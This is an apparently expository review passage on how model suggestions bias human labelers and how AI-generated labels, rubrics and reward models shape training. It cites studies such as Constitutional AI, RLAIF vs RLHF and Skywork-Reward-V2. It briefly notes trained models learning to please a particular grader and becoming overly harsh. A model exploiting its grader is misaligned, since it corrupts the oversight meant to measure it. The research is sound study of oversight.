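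For now, teams have to prevent contamination when they collect the human labels, because they can't count on detecting it afterwards. A larger audit wouldn't help either, because if the auditors of the 10,000 comments labeled 5,000 of them in the same way, they would just get a narrower interval around 27%.

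## Experiments on people who review model labels

The corrections described so far depend on human labels that don't repeat the model's errors. Many teams get those labels by having people check a model's suggestions, assuming reviewers will reject the bad ones. In experiments, reviewers catch some errors, but their labels are far from independent of the model's.

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara collected more than 7,000 labels from 410 online workers. Their main material was 200 quotes from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labeled each quote, using a codebook of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism," and could apply several to one quote. A control group worked without help, while three other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text, as the same text with a note that it came from AI, or as boxes already highlighted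 on the form. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, then with GPT-4 on 200 quotes from Boston.

The groups that saw suggestions took longer. The control group averaged 54 seconds per quote, compared with 66 seconds for the group with highlighted boxes and 78 to 79 for the groups with text. Some of the difference may come from an extra question that asked the assisted groups how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted groups also felt more confident in their answers.

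People's labels moved much closer to the model's when they saw its suggestions. The researchers counted a label as the group's decision if at least three of the five people chose it. Without suggestions, these decisions overlapped with GPT-4's labels 40% of the time. With suggestions, the overlap was 81–87%, and telling people the labels came from AI made little difference. The overlap with Llama's suggestions was lower, at 65%.

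Some of this shift may be an improvement, since a person with 20 labels to consider can easily overlook one. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring speakers' traits from text, found cases where a model caught what people had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian." Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to separate useful reminders from copied mistakes. But the shift was large enough to change a research finding. The label for people who based their vaccine decision on data applied to 4 quotes in the control group and 19 in the group with text suggestions.

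### Why reviewed labels make a poor reference set

The researchers also scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels using F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that match the human labels with the share of the human labels that the model found. A perfect score is 1.

| Label | GPT-4's F1 against blind labels | GPT-4's F1 against reviewed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
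| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Mistrust or skepticism | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Discussion of the post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, and only the answer key changed. Llama's average also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the key came from people who had reviewed Llama's suggestions.

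As with a weak judge's answer key, this can lead a team to choose the wrong model. Suppose Model X is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no items, Model Y is right on 80, and both are wrong on 6 items. Reviewers build the reference set from X's labels and accept 20 of its 30 mistakes, including 4 of the 6 that Y also made. X now scores 90. Y loses 16 points on items where it was right but the reviewers accepted X's mistake, and gains 4 for the shared mistakes they accepted. Its score falls to 68, so the team would pick X even though Y is more accurate.

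The usual quality checks wouldn't reveal the problem. Labelers agree more when they all see the same suggestions. In the New York data, the overlap between GPT-4's labels and the labels all five people chose rose from 8% without help to 38% with highlighted boxes. Schroeder and colleagues also included easy questions to test whether people understood the task. People failed 11.6% of them overall, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't.

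*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small trial. Four people who read the same AI-written critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show that the critique caused the closer agreement, but anyone who used agreement as a measure of quality would judge the new ratings better.

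### Which wrong suggestions people accept

When a task has a known right answer, researchers can count the errors reviewers miss. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure presented as correct "according to the AI," and had to accept or reject it. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make on such tables. They scored only the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

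The experiment varied three things at random. Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected a figure. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the others. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95, if they finished in the most accurate 10%.

Participants handled about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly, which isn't much better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every suggestion unread. Their success depended on the type of error. They caught 82% of figures with a misspelling or an invented value and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or row. But they caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counts, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

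Review can therefore make the remaining errors more one-sided. Suppose 100 of a model's labels are wrong, half because of misspellings and half because of a misapplied rule. At the rates in the experiment, reviewers would catch 41 of the misspellings and about 15 of the rule errors. That would leave about 44 errors, about 35 of them from the misapplied rule. One-sided errors can distort a later analysis, as they did in the simulated drug study.

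Having to type a correction made people reject fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared after the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics, but the drop in rejections remained. A team that labels dangerous medical advice would still have reason not to require typed corrections, because a missed error there does more harm than a false alarm.

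The bonus had no meaningful effect. It was small and hard to win, so a larger or more attainable one might work. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, also found no effect from a possible £6 bonus in an experiment on people who consulted a chatbot. The first three suggested figures also didn't affect how well people judged the next seven, even when all three were wrong.

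Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The researchers had surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week earlier. Those who were skeptical of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, although they also rejected more right ones. Beck and colleagues (2026) report the same result in the version published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. The finding is a correlation, and skeptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully they read. Still, AI developers probably like AI more than most people do, so they may miss more errors when they review their own models' labels.

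The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have done better alone. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes a hiring experiment that did include such a group. People choosing between job candidates showed little bias without recommendations, but when they saw recommendations from a severely biased system, they followed them around 90% of the time. Like preference labeling, choosing a candidate involves comparing options, although it is not data labeling.

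### When a model's help improves judgment

People can also find more errors with a model's help than without it. In an early example from OpenAI, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on mistakes in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers so that they would know which errors were there. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each answer. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

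Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. In tests on bugs that people had already found in ChatGPT's answers, these contractors wrote more complete reviews than contractors working without CriticGPT. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did alone. But they weren't more thorough than CriticGPT, so they mostly helped by removing false alarms.

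OpenAI also ran a version of CriticGPT on training data that one contractor had rated "flawless." When CriticGPT flagged a problem, people who checked the answer with the critique in view substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a rating that low only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some people may have accepted its critiques too easily. Even so, contractors clearly missed many faults when only one of them checked each answer.

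Models have improved greatly at coding since then, so these rates are out of date. McAleese and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that catching more bugs would lead to better-trained models. A tool that helps preference labelers produce better labels may not improve the model trained on those labels.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people judge whether 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini were accurate. A fact-checking model that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using the human labels for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

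The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the model's work. Unaided individuals were right on 69.3% of the 280 sentences. Those who saw only the model's search results and selected quotes were right on 73.3%, the only significant improvement. The quotes raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model's verdict was correct, and did no measurable harm where it was wrong (64.0% with the quotes, 61.5% without). Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 84–86% where the verdict was right, but lowered it below the unaided level where the verdict was wrong.

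A follow-up experiment collected enough ratings with the quotes to take a majority vote, which brought the accuracy of the combined system to 91.3%. That figure probably overstates how much the quotes help, because the follow-up was open to people who had already practiced the task. The researchers also chose the confidence cutoff on the same data they used to report the result. Based on the published accuracies, about 125 of the roughly 170 remaining errors were in sentences that the model labeled by itself and people never saw.

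By a third round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy across all the sentences, and the quotes no longer helped raters on the 280 hard ones. Seeing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than working alone. A team that tests its interface on new labelers should therefore test it again once they have more experience.

### Tasks too hard for an unaided person

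People need help most when they can't do a task alone, but that is also when they have the least basis for rejecting a bad suggestion. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 people without special expertise and gave them expert-level science questions, long documents and conversations that might contain deception. The researchers tested two kinds of help on items where GPT-5-mini was least confident.

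On 122 of those items, people were right 28.4% of the time unaided and 38.3% of the time when shown the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The model alone was right 37.7% of the time, so aided people beat it by the equivalent of less than one item. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. They also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

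The other method had the model split each question into smaller ones and pass on those it had low confidence in. A final call to the model combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but fell by 42 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each of these changes is based on only a few items. Accuracy did not improve on deception because the model divided the conversations by subject, for example into questions about gardening advice, and none of the smaller questions covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

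Combining people and the model raised accuracy on the full test set only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the model's confidence didn't identify those items well. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Jain and colleagues had more success because their model's confidence was a good guide to its errors. Experts might do better than these participants on the science questions, but they would still need a way to find the items the model gets wrong.

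### Labeling before seeing the model's answer

The simplest protection is to have people record their own label before they see the model's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this order. In the first, 150 people read witness statements about three defendants and judged their guilt. One group saw an AI's assessment before judging and the other saw it afterwards. For the third defendant, the assessment contradicted the evidence. Across the experiments, wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly when they saw the assessment before judging.

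Answering before consulting a model doesn't keep a person's final answer independent of it. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, questioned the chatbot GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the chatbot's own 75%.

Each participant had one question on which the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, and people ended up with the right answer on 72 of these 192 questions. In 40 of those 72, they drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. In another 20, the chatbot gave the right answer when they asked it. When the chatbot's direct answer was right, people ended up with the wrong answer about 18% of the time, and these errors lowered accuracy more than the 72 corrections raised it.

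The best arrangement is therefore to store the first label and the revised one separately. The first label belongs in an audit or a reference set, where independence matters most. The revised label may be better for training if the model's output drew attention to something the person had overlooked. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, labelers commit to a judgment, see an analysis and may then revise their answer. *WhoSaidIt* also hides the model's output until people have labeled the text. Both projects show that labeling first is practical, but neither compared it with showing the model's output first, so they don't show how much it helps.

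Blind labeling may take longer than reviewing a model's labels. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a project on emotions in text, compared the two in a trial with two labelers. The team chose review after blind labeling took about 50% more time and produced slightly lower agreement. Schroeder and colleagues, who had 410 people and a more complicated codebook, found that review saved no time, so a team should time both methods on its own task. The lower agreement is a weak reason to choose review, because a model's suggestions make labelers agree more even when the suggestions are wrong.

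### Other designs for review

Jain and colleagues found direct support for showing evidence instead of a verdict, at least for new raters checking facts. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, from the University of New Hampshire, proposes going further by having experts list the facts that a good answer must contain and a model check which answers contain them. For the warfarin question, a physician might list the bleeding risk and the advice to call a pharmacist. This design keeps people from anchoring on a verdict and from having to score a long answer with one number, which they do inconsistently. But the paper doesn't include an experiment comparing the design with others.

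Another option is to show people two conflicting answers. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) does this with historical documents, so reviewers have to choose between two models' outputs instead of just accepting one. Tests of related designs have had mixed results. When Recchia and colleagues showed people arguments for both answers before the conversation, accuracy improved on the questions that the chatbot got wrong, but the overall difference (73% compared with 69%) was not significant. In the DeepMind experiments, opposing arguments neither helped nor misled raters, who may have ignored them because there was so much to read. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people favored whichever answer came first, so a team that tries this should at least shuffle the order.

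A team can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting some. Suppose it inserts 50 wrong labels among a model's suggestions and reviewers catch 35, or 70%. If they also find 140 of the model's own errors, the model probably made about 200 (140/0.7), and about 60 remain. This estimate is sound only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A team that planted only misspellings in the emissions data would conclude that its reviewers caught 82% of errors and badly underestimate how many rule errors were left. McAleese and colleagues had the opposite problem because their inserted bugs were harder to spot than natural ones.

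It is less clear that planted errors make people more careful. Beck and colleagues suggest scattering them through a task and adapting the task to how people respond, but they haven't tested this. Their results give some reason for doubt, because three wrong suggestions at the start didn't improve later accuracy. But participants weren't told those suggestions were wrong, and immediate feedback might have more effect.

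Beck and colleagues propose having one group only accept or reject suggestions, to make objecting easier, while another group supplies the corrections. Their experiment supports part of the proposal, since people rejected more suggestions when they didn't have to type a replacement. They haven't tested the two-group arrangement, which might also produce more mistaken rejections for the second group to sort out.

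Reviewers also need to know what their job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most participants began by trying to grade every test themselves and compare their grades with the AI's. This is a more independent check than approving suggestions, but it uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. A blind random audit keeps much of the benefit and takes less time.

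## Training experiments that replace human labels with model labels

More accurate labels don't always produce a better model, so some researchers compare sets of labels by training a model on each and measuring how well the models perform.

### Constitutional AI

An influential early experiment at Anthropic, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), kept human labels for helpfulness but used a model to produce all the labels for harmlessness.

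The researchers started with a chatbot that training on human preference labels had made helpful but not careful. It answered 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a model had written the rest. The researchers asked the chatbot to criticize each reply according to a written principle and then rewrite the reply. In one example, the first reply recommended an app for breaking into a neighbor's wifi, and the rewrite advised against breaking in. The chatbot did this critique and rewrite four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the rewritten replies, together with ordinary helpful ones.

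In the second stage, this new model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and another model chose between them, again using a randomly chosen principle. One principle asked for the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." The researchers recorded the labeling model's probability for each reply, such as 70% and 30%, which worked much better than recording only its choice. They trained a reward model on these 182,831 model comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used its scores to train the final chatbot.

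Crowd workers judged the result less harmful than a chatbot trained on human labels for both qualities. It also almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that." But the workers who compared the finished chatbots had different instructions from those whose labels trained the older one. The earlier workers had tended to reward evasion, while the researchers told the later ones to prefer replies in which the chatbot explained its objection. Some of the improvement therefore came from a better guideline, which human labelers could have followed too.

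Too much training also exaggerated the new labeler's tendencies. Some chatbots became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts.

### AI feedback against human feedback

A year later, Google researchers compared the two kinds of label directly. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained small versions of PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, on preference labels from either people or a much larger PaLM 2. People then judged the trained models:

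| Measure | Trained on model labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the one trained on human feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Lee and colleagues estimated that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two kinds of label did no better than using human labels alone.

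Labels from a model that agreed with people less often worked nearly as well for training. The large PaLM 2 matched 78% of human choices between summaries, and the smallest version matched 63%. Models trained on their labels beat the starting model 71% and 68% of the time, respectively, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. One likely reason is that random mistakes weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose 80% of people prefer Answer A, and a labeler records the opposite choice at random a quarter of the time. The labels still favor A 65% of the time, so the reward model still gives A the higher score. Mistakes don't cancel out this way when a labeler always picks the longer answer.

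The human labels were also a fairly weak baseline. The harmlessness labels came from Anthropic's early crowd workers, as in *Constitutional AI*. The 88% shows that a model could beat those labels, but it doesn't show that a model could beat careful experts, whom Lee and colleagues still recommended as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

PaLM 2 is long out of date, and today's models would probably label these pairs better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, accepts that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. It also describes newer work that combines many biased model labels with a small number of good human ones. This changes the question from whether models can replace crowd workers to what human labels add when model labels are plentiful.

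### How a small human-labeled set guided millions of labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives the most detailed answer. Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contained some model-written text, and many of the labels were unreliable. The team wanted to find the pairs with reliable labels and train a reward model on them.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. In each round, people labeled some pairs and language models labeled others. The team trained a reward model on the model labels and tested it on the human ones. They then looked for new pairs resembling those the reward model had judged wrongly or with little confidence. When language models labeled these new pairs, their prompts included up to eight similar pairs that people had already labeled.

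The paper reports fewer than 500,000 fully human-checked pairs. At the stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, the total would be closer to 100,000.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without any new human labels. It used a reward model trained only on the human-checked pairs as a filter. A public label was kept if this model agreed with it and either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage also agreed. The two stages left 26 million pairs in total. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the filters kept and 92% of those that the filters reversed. Human judgment still guided the second stage through the filter and the examples in the prompts.

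### What the human labels added

The team tested several versions of the first round to see which parts of this process mattered. They scored the reward model from each version by how often it picked the better answer on standard tests.

| Way of choosing the added training pairs | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| Language models filter them without human examples | 0.1 points |
| People filter them | 2.3 points |
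| Language models see similar human-labeled pairs | 0.9 points over plain model labeling |

The gain of 0.1 may be just random variation. In the paper's text, the 2.3 is a gain over the starting reward model, but the chart's labels show changes between successive versions, so the baseline is unclear. Human curation made the largest difference on either reading.

A second test compared three ways for people to work, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0:

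| What the labelers had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus model-written guidance on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and other models as tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three groups contained different pairs, and reward models trained on them beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4 gain is therefore too small to mean much, but the 3.2 gain is well outside that range.

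People who saw only the answers did little better than the models in the first test. The large gain came from people who had to look up factual claims, could ask leading chatbots for help and had a model run any code. For many pairs with a checkable answer, a language model gave a verdict before the person looked. The rules banned relying completely on models, but these "human" labels were neither unaided nor blind. The test had no group of models with the same tools and no human guidance, so it can't show how much of the 3.2 points came from the people rather than the tools.

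The team also relabeled its human-checked pairs in several ways and counted how often the new labels matched the originals:

| Labeling method | Pairs with a checkable answer | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models and people | 87% | 77% |
| Models and people, with similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

Models alone trailed unaided people by 6 points on checkable pairs and by 13 on subjective ones. The original labels came from people with model tools, which favors methods that combine people and models. Even so, the pattern suggests that human guidance of models matters most where no one can look up the answer.

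The breakdown into 0.1, 2.3 and 0.9 points comes from a single round, because repeating it for the whole pipeline would have taken too long. But the team did run all eight rounds of the first stage with and without human guidance:

| Rounds completed | Public labels, unfiltered | Filtered by models alone | Filtered with human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 |
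| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 |

The advantage of human guidance grew from 2.5 to 4.8 points. When the team also added the pairs whose labels the process had rejected, with those labels reversed, the scores after eight rounds were 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without. These gaps may understate the value of human labels, because both versions used the same pairs, which the main pipeline had picked with the help of human labels.

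This result is compatible with the tie that Lee and colleagues found. They compared model labels with crowd labels on a fresh task, while the Skywork team measured how much an already good reward model improved with more data. Skywork's human labelers also had more time and better tools than ordinary crowd workers.

Another limitation is that cost kept the team from using the strongest reasoning models as labelers on a large scale. The labelers in the early rounds included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some much smaller models. The team later had all its labeling models, including newer ones with web search, judge the test pairs directly. This panel averaged 86.0, compared with 85.8 for the main reward model. The panel scored higher on a test with known right answers (89.6 to 83.4), but the reward model scored slightly higher on votes by chatbot users (77.3 to 75.7). A repeat with today's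 models might find a smaller benefit from human labels, particularly on questions with checkable answers.

### Rubrics as rewards

Another approach moves the human work from choosing between answers to writing criteria. An expert writes a rubric for each prompt, a model checks an answer against each criterion, and the resulting grade serves as the reward in training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the basic formula:

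$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{total weight of the criteria that the answer meets}}{\text{total weight of all the criteria}}$$

For the warfarin question, a physician might write four criteria, shown here with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential (1.0), important (0.7) and optional (0.3) ones:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the bleeding risk | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
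| Gives the warning first | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist or doctor | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Offers other ways to relieve the pain | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.89** | **0.48** |

If the physician had left out the second and third criteria, Answer B would score 1.00 and Answer A 0.77. Training would then push the chatbot toward long lists with the warning buried inside.

In the experiments, a small open model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini graded them, and training made the high-scoring answers more likely. In the most successful version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of adding up the weights.

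### Expert-written and model-written rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether it matters who writes the rubric, using HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which physicians had written criteria. They trained models on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the grader used during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
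| A reference answer but no rubric | 31.7% |
| A rubric by o3-mini, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric by o3-mini, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubrics written by OpenAI's o3-mini did as well as the physicians' when the model was given a reference answer. The test should have favored the physicians' rubrics, since it also used physicians' criteria. But a good reference answer also takes expertise, so providing one may only move the expert's work from writing criteria to writing or approving answers.

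Gunjal and colleagues give only weak evidence for their conclusion that rubrics written entirely by models fall short. In another of their tests, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, only 0.6 points below the physicians' rubrics, and the paper gives no error ranges for these scores. GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that particular grader scores highly.

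*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger advantage for human authors. On 1,147 pairs of answers, model judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. The models tended to miss requirements that the prompt only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. But the researchers had picked difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, and the experiment tested judging rather than training.

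Smaller comparisons also suggest that models miss less obvious criteria. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated model-written rubrics for AI agents at 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5 and expert-written ones at 4.4 to 4.6. The model-written rubrics sometimes left out special cases, such as what an agent should do when a website limits its requests. In *RUBAS* (2026), a project on agent safety, rubrics that people had revised were generally stricter than unrevised model-written ones.

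Newer methods test model-written rubrics before using them. In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts five rubrics, and a program checks each criterion against answers from a strong and a weak model. If 80% of the strong model's answers meet a criterion and only 50% of the weak model's do, the criterion favors the strong model by 30 points. The program keeps the rubric that favors the strong model most on average, adds missing criteria, and drops any criterion that the weak model meets over 10 points more often than the strong one. In training on HealthBench, these rubrics gave 4.5% better results than those from the best rival method. Models wrote both sets of rubrics, so this result doesn't show how either compares with expert-written ones.

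The check also assumes that the stronger model gives better answers in every respect. If a newer chatbot flatters users more than an older one, the program could drop a criterion against flattery because the newer model fails it more often. A person who reads the deleted criteria could catch this.

How well a rubric works also depends on how the grader reads it. Rao and Callison-Burch found that model judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels on all seven graded-scale datasets they tested. If every grader misses a convention that the expert had in mind, as may have happened with the English learners' essays, training will reward answers that fit the graders' reading. Before using a rubric in training, a team should therefore have the people who wrote it grade a sample of answers blind, then compare their grades with the model's.

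### Whose preferences the scores reflect

Most of the tests behind these results measure whether a model picks an answer that is correct, is safe or follows instructions. Of the seven tests in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, two use questions with known answers and one checks whether the model notices small errors in well-written answers. Only one consists of votes by ordinary chatbot users, who chose to visit a site that compares chatbots. HealthBench measures what physicians want from a health answer, which may differ from what patients want.

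A high score on such tests is little evidence of how a reward model handles questions on which people legitimately disagree. Suppose two reward models agree on every pair with a checkable answer, but when a pair contains a blunt reply and a gentle one, one model scores the blunt reply higher and the other scores the gentle reply higher. A test of only checkable pairs would give them the same score, though they would train very different chatbots. The test also wouldn't show whether a chatbot had amplified its labelers' opinions or inherited traits from the model that labeled its data.

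Fewer than 20 people, including some of the paper's authors, produced the human labels in the Skywork project, and about 95% of the pairs were in English. Labelers followed guidelines that models had drafted for each pair, gave priority to questions with clear answers and skipped pairs they couldn't decide. The paper acknowledges that this approach may miss minority preferences. The 3.2-point gain is therefore evidence that careful checking helps, but not that the project learned what the public wants.

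The researchers at Anthropic made their choices more visible by writing them down. They say they chose their 16 principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way" and that a larger group of stakeholders should develop future ones. In Coyne's terms, the model that applied the principles extended the designers' judgment, and no one outside the company had any authority over the result.

A team could find out whose preferences a model has learned by asking people from different groups to label the same subjective pairs blind. It could then report how often the model agrees with each group, alongside how often members of that group agree with each other. An overall average might look respectable even if the model agreed with one group 80% of the time and another 55%.

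## Experiments on how label bias becomes model values

Asking different groups to label the same pairs can show whose preferences a model has learned, but not how training produced them. To study that, researchers have to choose the bias in the labels, train a model on them, and examine the result. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions from American opinion surveys.

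They compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. That left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They used half of these questions for training, each in 25 rewordings. For each pair of groups, they built eleven training sets, in which the share of examples labeled with the first group's answer ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

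The experiments started with three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B), which had learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Training used three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the labeled answer. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to rank one group's answer above the other's. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), it produces eight answers to a question, and training reinforces those that match the label. All five training paths began with SFT, and four then added DPO, GRPO or both, in either order. The earlier stages used evenly split labels so that only the last stage was lopsided.

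The agreement score is the share of matching answers that match the first group. If the model gives the first group's answer on $n_1$ questions and the second group's on $n_2$,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Suppose 70% of the labels come from Democrats, and the trained model gives the Democratic answer on 90 of 100 questions and the Republican answer on 10, so its agreement score is 0.9. The amplification score is how far the agreement score exceeds the Democratic share of the labels, here 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. A model that gave 70 Democratic answers would have an amplification score of 0.

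These are the average amplification scores over the three models and three pairs of groups. The highest possible average is 0.25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |

All five paths amplified the imbalance on covered questions, as did 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and path. On other questions, the models still leaned toward the group that had supplied most of the labels, but usually less than the labels did. Adding five times as many ordinary test questions to the SFT data didn't remove the amplification.

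### Whether the score exaggerates the effect

The agreement score counts only the model's most likely answer, and that alone could create an imbalance. Suppose a model trained on labels that are 70% Democratic copies them exactly, giving every Democratic answer a probability of 70%. Its most likely answer is then the Democratic one on every question, so its agreement score is 1.0 and its amplification is 0.3.

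Liu and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores from the models' full probabilities, measuring whether these were closer to one group's survey answers or the other's. Amplification was smaller on all five paths, especially after SFT alone, but didn't disappear.

This check is weaker than it looks because the two groups often gave similar answers. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans chose an answer and the model gives it 70%, the model's figure is higher than either group's. The new score is then also 1.0, even though the model has only copied its labels.

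Better evidence comes from how certain the models were when their labels were evenly split. A certainty score of 0 means equal probabilities on all options, and 1 means all the probability is on one option. A model that split its probability evenly between two answers would score between 0 and 0.57, depending on the number of options. After SFT alone, the models scored below 0.25. On the three paths that included DPO, they scored from about 0.7 to over 0.9. DPO had made the models' probabilities more extreme than the labels, so the choice of the most likely answer can't be the whole explanation.

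Theory predicts this for DPO. Under the formula for β in the first section, a model that starts with even odds and learns from a 70% preference, with the β of 0.1 used here, should end up giving the majority's answer 99.98% of the time. After SFT alone, most of the effect may come from picking the most likely answer. Users could see the same result either way, since a chatbot that always gives its most likely answer never expresses the 30% view.

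Training the models to reason before answering largely removed the amplification. For this test, GPT-5.4 wrote a short argument for each group's answer, and the models learned to produce such an argument before choosing. Their agreement scores then stayed close to each group's share of the labels, which means they still learned the bias in those labels.

A more serious doubt is whether the models had learned opinions. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the lean mostly reversed too. A model that had learned Democratic opinions should have kept choosing the same answers in their new positions. On the covered religion questions, the evangelical answer had the higher option number 67% of the time, so a habit of picking high numbers could look like evangelical opinion. The experiment is good evidence that training can exaggerate a pattern in the labels, but weaker evidence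 that the pattern was a set of opinions.

### What later training can undo

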